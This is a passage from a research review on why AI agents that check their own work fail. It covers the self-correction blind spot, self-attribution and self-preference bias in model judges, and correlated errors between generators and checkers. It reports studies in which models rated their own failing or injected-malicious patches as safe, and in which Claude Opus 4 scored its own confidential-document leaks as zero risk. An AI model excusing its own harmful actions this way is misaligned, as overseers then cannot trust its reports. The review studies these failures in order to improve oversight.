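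Another auditor changed 22 answers to questions about long conversations from the LoCoMo test. It improved 2 and made 6 worse, 3 of them by replacing a correct answer with a hedge. Even so, the rate at which it broke right answers, $b$, may not have exceeded the rate at which it fixed wrong ones, $r$. The agent answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so it had roughly four times as many right answers to break as wrong ones to fix. In that case, the auditor would have done more harm than good because the agent's accuracy started above its limit.

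These counts are small enough that either result could be chance, and the auditors used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are no longer leading models. A contrary result came from whole runs on LoCoMo, where a version with this auditor and a second one scored 82.2%, against 80.3% for the version that Parashar and colleagues kept. They give more weight to the comparison of individual answers, because it holds the evidence fixed and changes only the auditor.

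Checks worked better when they ran earlier, while the agent was writing something down. On AMA-Bench, the agent takes notes on the record before it answers any questions. A check compared each new note with the passage it came from, and it flagged and repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. That figure counts changed notes, not right answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the auditor's 5 repairs and 9 breakages. Removing early checks from finished systems and rerunning the final tests gave firmer evidence. On LoCoMo, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.2%. On UltraHorizon, where an agent must discover the rules of an unfamiliar environment, the score fell from 70.8 to 64.1 out of 100.

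Checking early is easier because it compares one claim with one passage, and a corrected note improves every later answer that relies on it. But checking early is not enough. On UltraHorizon, a check that tests each proposed rule against past observations was at first so strict that the agent submitted an answer in only two of six runs. An early check also can't catch a lie in the source it relies on, such as the false bug report about leap years.

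### Would an agent that welcomes correction improve anyway?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a June 2017 post, *Corrigibility*, that an agent can start with flaws and still converge on good behaviour, provided it wants people to correct it. A corrigible agent, in his sense, helps people find and correct mistakes in its design, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. It may have an imperfect idea of what its overseer wants, but it can still predict that the overseer would want that idea to improve, so it will help to improve it. For the same reason, if it builds a successor, it will try to give the successor the overseer's preferences and not its own distorted version of them.

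Many different starting points would then lead to the same acceptable outcome. Christiano calls this set of starting points a "broad basin of attraction". He compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes correct small missteps, rather than balancing on a beam. He acknowledges that some small changes could still lead an agent away from the acceptable outcome.

Convergence doesn't guarantee correct work. The loop in the two-rate model also converges from every starting point, but under attack it converges on 50% correct. A corrigible agent of the kind Christiano describes might do better, because it would try to improve its own rates, but it would need some way to tell whether a change to its checks had made them better.

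Being willing to accept correction does not supply this. Suppose the agent acts on a share $w$ of its checker's verdicts. Let $d$ be the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, and let $p$ be the share of detected faults that the agent fixes when it acts, and $q$ the share of falsely flagged work that it breaks. Then $r = wdp$ and $b = wfq$, so the limit is

$$a^* = \frac{wdp}{wdp + wfq} = \frac{dp}{dp + fq}$$

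The agent's willingness $w$ to act on its verdicts cancels out of the limit, so it affects only how quickly the agent gets there. If an attacker has corrupted the verdicts, a more willing agent does the damage faster. For example, a corrigible billing agent would rewrite correct code in response to a complaint forged in the project maintainer's name, because it is trying to help.

In his post, Christiano sets aside the question of whether the agent's predictions about its overseer stay reliable on unusual inputs. He suggests adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, and acknowledges that learned corrigibility is "not itself an adequate protection" against such failures.

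In December 2025 Jeremy Gillen published a critical reply, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He argues that improvement by trial and error depends on seeing problems, understanding them and designing fixes. His analogy is a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but must deliver a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Leaks show up on the lake and are easy to fix. Once they are fixed, further tests on the lake reveal nothing new, and the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Gillen expects developers to fix the visible faults in an AI system and then have nothing to guide further fixes, while the most important faults remain. Training a model on examples of its bad behaviour may make this worse, because it can remove the behaviour that was evidence of a fault without removing the cause.

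A commenter asked why an AI could not notice problems as they emerge and report them. Gillen agreed that it could when the change is gradual, but he expects many changes to be too quick or too messy to catch. He also accepts that every problem found and fixed improves the odds somewhat. The two disagree largely about how many serious faults give some warning while the system would still report them.

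Gillen's argument is closer to the case of an agent under attack, since an attacker who suppresses detection also leaves the repair loop with no detected failures to fix. But in his argument, evidence is missing because the tests differ from real use, not because someone has tampered with them. The ship's tests on the lake are incomplete, but any leak they reveal is real. A corrupted check can report leaks that don't exist and lead the agent to repair sound work, which neither post discusses. Gillen does mention active adversaries in a remark on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. He notes that the cycle of repair continues in that case because people keep finding new jailbreaks and developers keep patching them. That cycle depends on somebody noticing that the attack worked, and an agent that relies on a corrupted check may have no way to notice.

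## Why do models excuse errors in their own work that they catch in the work of others?

A model that misses an error may not know enough to recognize it, or it may know enough but let the error pass because the work is its own. To tell these cases apart, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed models the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the user asked only the question, and the model had to continue a reply that already began with the wrong answer, as if the model had just written it. Only the marker showing who was speaking differed between the two versions.

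Tsui counted how often the model ended up with the right answer and measured the gap as

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{error in the model's own reply})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}$$

A gap of 0% means the model corrects an error as often in its own reply as in a user's message, and a gap of 100% means it never corrects the error in its own reply. Tsui calls this gap the "self-correction blind spot". It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. For every 100 errors these models corrected in a user's message, they corrected roughly 35 in their own replies. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that allow this kind of test, had a gap of 41.4%.

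The test has three parts: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions in which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and 448 harder solutions with mistakes that language models actually made. The table gives the average share of correct final answers.

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Own reply, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 88% | 18% | 80% |
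| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the wrong answer in the model's reply and let the model continue. This closed 89.3% of the gap on average. The word contains no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these mistakes.

The test may exaggerate the effect, though, because a model whose reply already contains a finished answer can stop, while a model that receives a message has to write something. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the position in the conversation. Every item also contains an error, so the test measures how often "Wait" leads to a correction but not how often it would make a model abandon a right answer. In the two-rate model of repeated repair, it measures something like $r$ but not $b$.

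### One wrong claim under four labels

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the notes a model writes to itself while solving a problem. They kept only the problems on which the model carried on without correcting the claim, then told the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result. In some runs, the claim appeared only in the model's notes. In others, they gave the same audit instruction but also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a calculator's output or an entry in the agent's memory.

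This table shows how often the model explicitly named the claim and rejected it, in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and task:

| Model and task | Own thought only | User message | Tool result | Memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
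| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning), mathematics | 53% | 50% | 53% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning), mathematics | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

Relabelling raised the rate significantly in 10 of the 12 settings, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. Nine of these gains remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Each setting had only 30 problems, so one problem changes the rate by 3.3 points and the individual figures are rough. In the two settings without a significant gain, the models already flagged at least two-thirds of the errors in their own thoughts, which left little room for improvement.

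Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues tried to separate the label's effect from that of the repetition. When they repeated the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's own thoughts, the rate rose only from 17% to 23%. The rate was 33% to 40% when they set the repeated claim apart with brackets or another neutral marker, and 70% when they presented it as a memory entry. Some of the effect therefore comes from separating the claim from the surrounding text. The wording of the label matters too. Replacing only the word "memory" in the memory entry with a nonsense word gave a rate of 30%, no better than with brackets. Both this result and Llama's near-total failure to reject the wrong arithmetic when it came from a tool are hard to explain if the effect depends only on the speaker's role.

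Telling the model to distrust itself worked badly. Warning Qwen2.5-72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate from 17% to 3%, and warning it about its arithmetic lowered the rate to zero. Asking it to restate and verify its intermediate results raised the rate to 23%. The hostile-critic prompt that Mohsin and colleagues gave their coding agent also failed to help. Like the other prompts, it left the work in the model's own conversation.

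These rates count explicit flagging, and a model can reach the right answer without it. Qwen2.5-72B named the wrong claim in its own thoughts on 17% of the problems but gave the right final answer on 77%. For Llama-3.3-70B in mathematics, the figures were 0% and 70%. The models often recalculated the value and moved on without saying that the earlier one was wrong. Relabelling changed the share of right final answers by between −13 and +17 percentage points, but no change was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that relabelling improves the finished work. However, the self-repair criterion requires the checker to report the fault as well as detect it, and a silent correction leaves the wrong claim on record, where a later step could reuse it.

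Chen and colleagues also ran the reverse test, checking whether a wrong claim from outside could mislead the models on problems they had solved correctly. In five experiments, the two models adopted the outside claim at most 3.3% of the time, about as often as they made the same mistake when no claim was inserted. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the claim 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own thoughts. This is hard to reconcile with the 77% of right answers in the main experiment, although the problems and prompts differed. Resistance to outside claims also weakened when the researchers added an instruction to treat the memory entry as true and not verify it, with adoption rising from 3.3% to 70%.

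### Lenient ratings for the agent's own actions

A self-auditing agent usually has to judge a whole piece of work, such as a patch, rather than a single planted claim. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code patches and other actions for correctness or risk. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other two setups, the model rated the patch either in the same reply in which it wrote it or one turn later. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn, though not every model did so in every setting.

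For code, Khullar and colleagues could compare the ratings with test results. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the rating came one turn after the patch, and to 0.89 when both were in the same reply, which means GPT-5 ranked about 11 in 100 pairs the wrong way round instead of about 1. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for failing patches, so an agent that releases every patch above a fixed rating would let more faulty ones through.

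The baseline of 0.99 is surprisingly high, given that Cuadron and Gupta found verdicts on finished code to be near chance. The patches in the ratings experiment were probably much easier to tell apart, so the fall from 0.99 is more informative than the baseline itself.

Another experiment looked at patches that the models wrote after following malicious instructions planted in the code they were working on. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. An attacker who gets the generator to write a harmful patch may therefore face a more lenient checker without having influenced the check. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it rated the same leaks as its own actions. Large shifts towards greater caution were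 five to ten times rarer.

The bias seems to require both that the model produced the work and that the work sits in the model's turn. GPT-5 gave its own patches well-ordered ratings in a new conversation, where only the first condition held. Claude Sonnet 4 also reached 0.99 on GPT-5's patches when the researchers placed them in Claude's previous turn, where only the second condition held. Code ratings showed the same pattern across pairs of models, with the largest shifts when a model rated its own output. In a set of computer-use scenarios, though, ratings shifted even for actions that the model had not produced.

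This makes the problem easy to overlook. A developer who tests a checker on a fixed collection of patches from other models may measure 0.99, then deploy it in an agent where it scores 0.89. Khullar and colleagues suggest moving the work to a new context. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes separate sessions for the same reason, though it doesn't measure Tsui's gap directly. Khullar and colleagues' experiments used short, simple exchanges, so they don't show how strong the bias becomes over a long run.

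### Does a judge prefer its own answers?

Older research has tested whether a model favours its own answer when comparing several, a tendency known as self-preference. This differs from the bias in the ratings experiment, where the work stays the same and only its position changes. A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, or because it judges them with the same mistaken belief it had when it wrote them.

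*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and then rank all eight answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Even the models with the weakest answers favoured their own. This comparison accounts for answer quality as the other judges see it, but it doesn't show whether a judge favours its answer because it recognises it as its own or because it shares the medical beliefs behind it.

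Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, addressed this problem with a control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a rival's, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from a different model. If $s(A, B)$ is the probability that the judge prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$, the excess preference for its own work is

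$$\Delta s = s(\text{own poor answer}, \text{better answer}) - s(\text{other model's poor answer}, \text{better answer})$$

A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will often choose a poor answer no matter who wrote it, and the subtraction removes the effect of those errors. When Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experiments, it accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

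Favouritism may matter more in capable models. In a test of helpfulness, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own worse answer 37.6% of the time, but only 4.9 percentage points of that were excess preference for its own answers. The larger Qwen2.5-32B did so less often, 22.3% of the time, but 11.9 points of that were excess preference. These results come from one test of one old model family.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, so the selections contained no text written by the models. The models then rated their own and one another's selections. Without labels, seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average. This preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for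 the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between them. Each of those judges gave one of two adjacent scores in at least 81% of its ratings.

The preference returned when selections were labelled. On a seven-point scale, judges gave an average of about 4.9 to selections labelled "your own" and 4.5 to those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. Khullar and colleagues concluded that stating the author in words has little effect, but the shifts they found were about as large, typically up to half a point out of ten. They found much larger shifts when the work was in the model's own turn. Story selections also have no correct answer, so a label can sway the judge more easily.

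### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four broad explanations for why models let their own errors pass. These explanations predict different effects from relabeling an error as outside text or training the model on examples of self-correction.

| Explanation | Effect of an outside label | Effect of training on self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability to see the error | None | None, unless the examples teach the missing knowledge |
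| Its training data contained few self-corrections | More corrections | The gap shrinks |
| It treats its own turn in the conversation differently | More corrections | The gap shrinks if the model learns to question its own turn |
| Errors grow inside the model as it writes | None, if the text is the same | The gap shrinks only if training slows the growth |

The experiments with "Wait" and with relabelled claims suggest that **missing ability** isn't the full explanation, because the same model corrected the same error once the presentation changed. But those errors were planted, and a model's real mistakes are often ones it doesn't know how to avoid. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they knew enough to catch at least that share. They may have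 lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, but failing to correct an error in a user's text doesn't prove this.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) adds some indirect support. It found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and proposes that strong models make "deeper" errors that are harder to correct. The terminal agents in the study by Luo and colleagues fit this pattern. For mistakes a model really makes, missing ability may therefore explain more than the 64.5% gap suggests, but it can't explain why GPT-5 rated its own patches higher in one conversation than in another.

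Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a model's past errors make new ones more likely. Models had to keep a running total, looking up each new number in a list they had been given. The researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong totals, then scored only whether the model's next update was right, given the total it started from. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models showed the effect too, but reasoning models did not. This is good evidence that past errors lead to new ones, but the experiment didn't test whether models notice old errors. It also didn't present the same record as somebody else's work, so it can't show whether ownership matters.

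Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical version of this explanation. They write $h_t$ for the model's internal state at step $t$, and describe how a small disturbance passes from one step to the next with a matrix $J_t$, the derivative of each state with respect to the one before it. Multiplying the matrices gives the effect over $T$ steps:

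$$F_T = J_T \cdots J_2 J_1$$

The spectral radius $\rho(F_T)$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $F_T$. When $F_T$ is applied repeatedly, every disturbance fades if the spectral radius is below 1, and some disturbances grow if it is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot if and only if $\rho(F_T) \geq 1$, because an error that doesn't fade makes the model as confident in the wrong continuation as in the right one.

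The argument assumes that the matrices have bounded size, that $F_T$ has a single leading eigenvalue, and that each state equals the previous state plus a smooth update. The last assumption doesn't fit a standard transformer, the design behind most language models. In a transformer, states add up this way from one layer to the next at a single position in the text, but information from earlier positions reaches later ones through attention. The proof also treats a user's error as text and the model's own error as a disturbance to its internal state. In Tsui's test, both errors enter the model as text, so the proof doesn't describe the comparison it is supposed to explain.

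The theory has trouble with "Wait" as well. It predicts that a word triggers correction if its effect on the internal state, $\kappa$, satisfies

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

Petrova and Vejsiu concede that this threshold is meaningless when $\rho \geq 1$, which is exactly when they say the blind spot occurs. They check it against "Wait" at $\rho = 0.95$, where their theory predicts no blind spot to remove.

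They report $\rho$ of 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary language models with blind spots of about 64% and 62%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots of 10% and 7%. These measurements don't favor their account over the training-data explanation, which predicts the same pattern because the models also differ in training. The paper elsewhere gives 64.5% as the average blind spot for these four models before any intervention, but the four rates average 36%.

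Tsui tested whether conversational role affects self-correction by changing the model's internal activity directly. Tsui recorded the activity when an error was in the user's message and when it was in the model's reply, and calculated the average difference. Removing this difference while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own reply raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. The model got 65.2% right when the error was in the user's message, so the intervention closed a little over a third of the gap. This is causal evidence that role matters, at least in the two small models Tsui examined this way. Role isn't the only influence, because adding "Wait" also helped a great deal but barely changed the activity in the direction Tsui had removed.

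Merely seeing that an answer is its own can also make a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city and then reconsider, in some cases after advice from a supposed second model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first choice was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Some of the changes with a hidden answer were just fresh guesses, since the model no longer knew what it had chosen. The model also gave advice that contradicted it more weight than the adviser's stated accuracy justified. An agent may therefore approve its own work too readily when left alone and abandon correct work too readily when someone criticises it.

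Tsui counted words that signal a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in the examples used to train models to answer questions. The typical example contained none in ordinary collections, but in two collections written by reasoning models it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. People who write example answers usually leave out their wrong turns, so models trained on these answers get few examples of someone correcting a mistake partway through.

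To test whether this causes the gap, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, which reduced the gap by 76%. On school mathematics, the model went from correcting 1.9% of its own errors to correcting 36.3%. A small part of the reduction came from the model correcting fewer of the user's errors than before (55.6%, down from 65.2%). More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so they probably taught the model a habit of correction rather than facts it lacked. This explanation is compatible with the one about roles, because training on polished answers may teach a model to treat its own turn as settled.

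Reasoning models should then have little trouble with their own errors, and in Tsui's test the gap was small or absent for them. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the planted claim in all 57 trials that Chen and colleagues gave it, although Qwen3-30B still improved by 30 points when the claim came from memory. However, when Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of its own code, they found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

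A model's familiarity with its own writing doesn't seem to fully explain this leniency. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared a judge's own outputs with other models' outputs that were equally predictable to the judge. On coding problems, the judges still favoured their own outputs, with a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no preference. The ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly recognised as its own. On health questions, the preference almost vanished once predictability was matched, with a ratio of 1.03.

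The failure to correct a planted error and the leniency towards finished work may therefore have different causes. The model had not made the errors Tsui planted, and changing the speaker was enough to make it miss them. In the code ratings, the strongest bias appeared only when the model had actually written the patch. Training on self-correction could fix the first problem but not the second. If so, the billing agent might correct a mistake in its leap-year calculation while working, then rate the finished patch too highly because it wrote it.

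## Do a generator and its checker miss the same things?

A checker built on a different model isn't reviewing its own work, but it may still make the same mistakes as the generator. If both models have learned the wrong leap-year rule, even a strict checker will approve a patch that uses it. How much the second model helps therefore depends on how often both models miss the same faults.

### The chance that both miss

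Suppose reviewer A misses a fault with probability $p_A$ and reviewer B misses it with probability $p_B$. In a self-auditing agent, A is the generator, which lets the fault into its work unnoticed, and B is the checker. Let $M_A$ be 1 if A misses the fault and 0 otherwise, and define $M_B$ the same way. The product $M_A M_B$ is 1 only when both miss, so the covariance of the two is

$$\text{Cov}(M_A, M_B) = \Pr[\text{both miss}] - p_A p_B$$

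The correlation $\rho$ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, $\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)}$ and $\sqrt{p_B(1-p_B)}$. Rearranging gives the formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply to AI auditors:

$$\Pr[\text{both miss}] = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

If each reviewer misses 30% of faults, the first term is 0.09 and the square root is 0.21. The share of faults that both miss is 9% when their misses are independent, about 17% when the correlation is 0.4, and 30% when it is 1.

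The checker catches fewer of the faults that got past the generator when the two tend to miss the same things. If their misses are independent, the checker catches 70% of these faults. At a correlation of 0.4 it catches 42%, and at a correlation of 1 it catches none. A test on other models' faults could therefore overstate the detection rate, even for a checker with no bias towards its own work.

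### Why more checkers of the same kind stop helping

Ghanem and Al-Bander explain the correlation with a model from reliability engineering. Two reviewers may share components, such as the underlying model, its training data or the tools that fetch their evidence. With probability $\gamma$, something in a shared component makes every reviewer miss the fault, which is a common-cause failure. Otherwise each reviewer misses it independently with probability $q$. For one reviewer, and then for $k$ reviewers together, this gives

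$$p = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,q$$
$$\Pr[\text{all } k \text{ miss}] = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,q^k$$

As $k$ grows, $q^k$ shrinks towards zero and $\gamma$ does not change. In the example with $p = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.4$, the shared part $\gamma$ is 14.6% and $q$ is 18%. Two reviewers both miss 17.4% of faults, three all miss 15.1%, and a hundred would still all miss 14.6%. One reviewer that shared nothing with the generator would bring the figure down to 9%, which is lower than any number of reviewers of the same kind as the generator could reach.

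Engineers call $\gamma/p$ the beta factor. It is the share of a reviewer's misses that have a common cause, and in this example it is 49%. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the expected range in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 is 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics that are deliberately designed differently from each other.

The floor at $\gamma$ follows from the strong assumption that a shared cause makes every reviewer miss with certainty. An older explanation of joint failure doesn't require shared components.

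### Twenty-seven programs and a missile interceptor

In 1978 Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a wrong majority should be very rare.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail on the same inputs. Twenty-seven students at two universities, without talking to one another, each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random inputs, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

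Eckhardt and Lee had a simple account of how this can happen. Some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer gets input $x$ wrong. Two programmers who work entirely apart both get it wrong with probability $\theta(x)^2$, and averaging over the inputs gives

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}] = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

where $p$ is the average of $\theta$. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive and the two fail together more often than $p^2$. Set beside the formula for two reviewers, this means that $\rho = \text{Var}(\theta)/(p(1-p))$. Suppose reviewers miss half of all faults 5% of the time and the other half 55% of the time. Each misses 30% overall, but any two miss 15% together, a correlation of about 0.3 between reviewers who have nothing in common.

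The two explanations can make the same predictions for pairs of reviewers but different ones for larger groups. In the table, each reviewer misses 30% of faults, and the last two columns use a correlation of 0.4. The difficulty column assumes that $\theta$ follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for a probability that varies.

| Number of reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if difficulty varies | All miss, if there is a common cause |
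|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12.2% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 7.6% | 14.7% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 3.8% | 14.6% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a calculation from pairs gives only an upper limit on the floor. The true floor could be anywhere from zero to that limit, and finding it requires looking at groups of three or more.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Across a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

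Most of the errors came from one geometric calculation. The program has to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal, and in programs from four of the five agent systems tested. This fits the difficulty explanation well, but the models also learned from much the same text, and that shared training is just as plausible a cause here.

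Voting still helped on average. When Ron and colleagues had the programs vote in every possible group of three, mean failures per million fell from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The worst group still failed on 419 inputs, because two programs that share a mistake outvote the correct one.

### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked how much a panel of model judges gains from its size. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair had already been labelled by 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

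To express the overlap in the judges' errors as a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling. If each of $k$ judges errs with probability $p$ and every pair of judges has error correlation $\bar\phi$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\bar\phi\right]$$

For $n$ independent judges the variance is $p(1-p)/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the number of effective votes:

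$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise this number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation where judges with the same error rates voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Rewording the prompt barely changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 votes, and it was 1.99 on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

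Ten human annotators were worth 5.8 votes on the same sentences. On two other sets, they were worth 4.8 and 4.0, while the models were worth 2.35 and 2.48. The comparison somewhat favors people. Kohli simulated the ten annotators by drawing from the pooled labels of a hundred people, which removes any habits an individual carries from one item to the next. The same hundred people also define the right answer, so when a pair of sentences is ambiguous, nine models that agree on the minority reading all count as wrong. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

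Nine judges are also enough to compare the two explanations of joint failure. The judges' average error rate was 32.5%, and the correlation was 0.391. Given those values, the common-cause model predicts that all nine will be wrong on 15.8% of the items and all nine right on 11.6%. The difficulty model predicts 4.7% and 28.8%. Of 1,000 items, Kohli found that all nine were wrong on 5.1% and all nine right on 29.0%.

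The difficulty model fits remarkably well for one that treats all nine judges as interchangeable. So at least on this task, the items seem to range gradually from easy to hard, with no large group of faults that every judge would always miss. If so, a tenth or twentieth checker would still catch a few more faults, provided that a single objection is enough to block release. Under that rule, each new checker also adds its own false alarms.

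Models make correlated errors when answering questions as well as when judging answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one-third expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, on questions with more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

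These percentages show how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they don't measure $\rho$. Making the same mistake matters for a checker that solves the problem itself and compares answers, because it passes a wrong answer only if it has made that mistake too. Random choice is also an easy baseline to exceed, because question-writers make some wrong options tempting, and any error in the answer key would make two models that chose the right answer appear to agree on a wrong one.

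Kim and colleagues also found that, in both sets, more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even across companies. In the set of 71 models, the rate of shared mistakes was 2.2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and about 5.5 points higher for each extra standard deviation of accuracy in either model. In the larger set, the effect of company was larger, at 6.6 points, and the effect of accuracy was smaller. Using one model's answers to grade the others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grader's company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

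*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even closer resemblance in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Some of this correlation would appear with any three competent forecasters, because a surprising event makes them all wrong in the same direction.

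### Faults that are simply hard to see

A checker can miss many faults without sharing any of the generator's beliefs. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested one checker, GPT-4o-mini, on solutions to school mathematics problems from Qwen2.5 models of six sizes. Without seeing the right answers, it accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest model and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large. Since the checker was the same throughout, the larger model's mistakes must have been more convincing.

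Better checkers reversed this. On harder problems with a mid-sized generator, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong solutions, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini accepted between 5% and 9%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected roughly 15% of the right ones.

Rajput and colleagues also simulated how much several checkers would help if their blind spots were independent. Each simulated checker approved everything in a random region that covered 70% of the inputs. One checker missed 76% of the generator's errors. Four checkers missed 40% when a single objection was enough to reject an answer. The share of wrong answers that reached users fell from 25% to 14%, with four times as many checks. Perfect independence would have cut the miss rate to about $0.7^4$, or 24%, but outside their blind regions the checkers occasionally made the same mistake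 as the generator. The simulation assumed that the blind regions were independent, and if all four checkers had shared the same one, the extra three would have added almost nothing.

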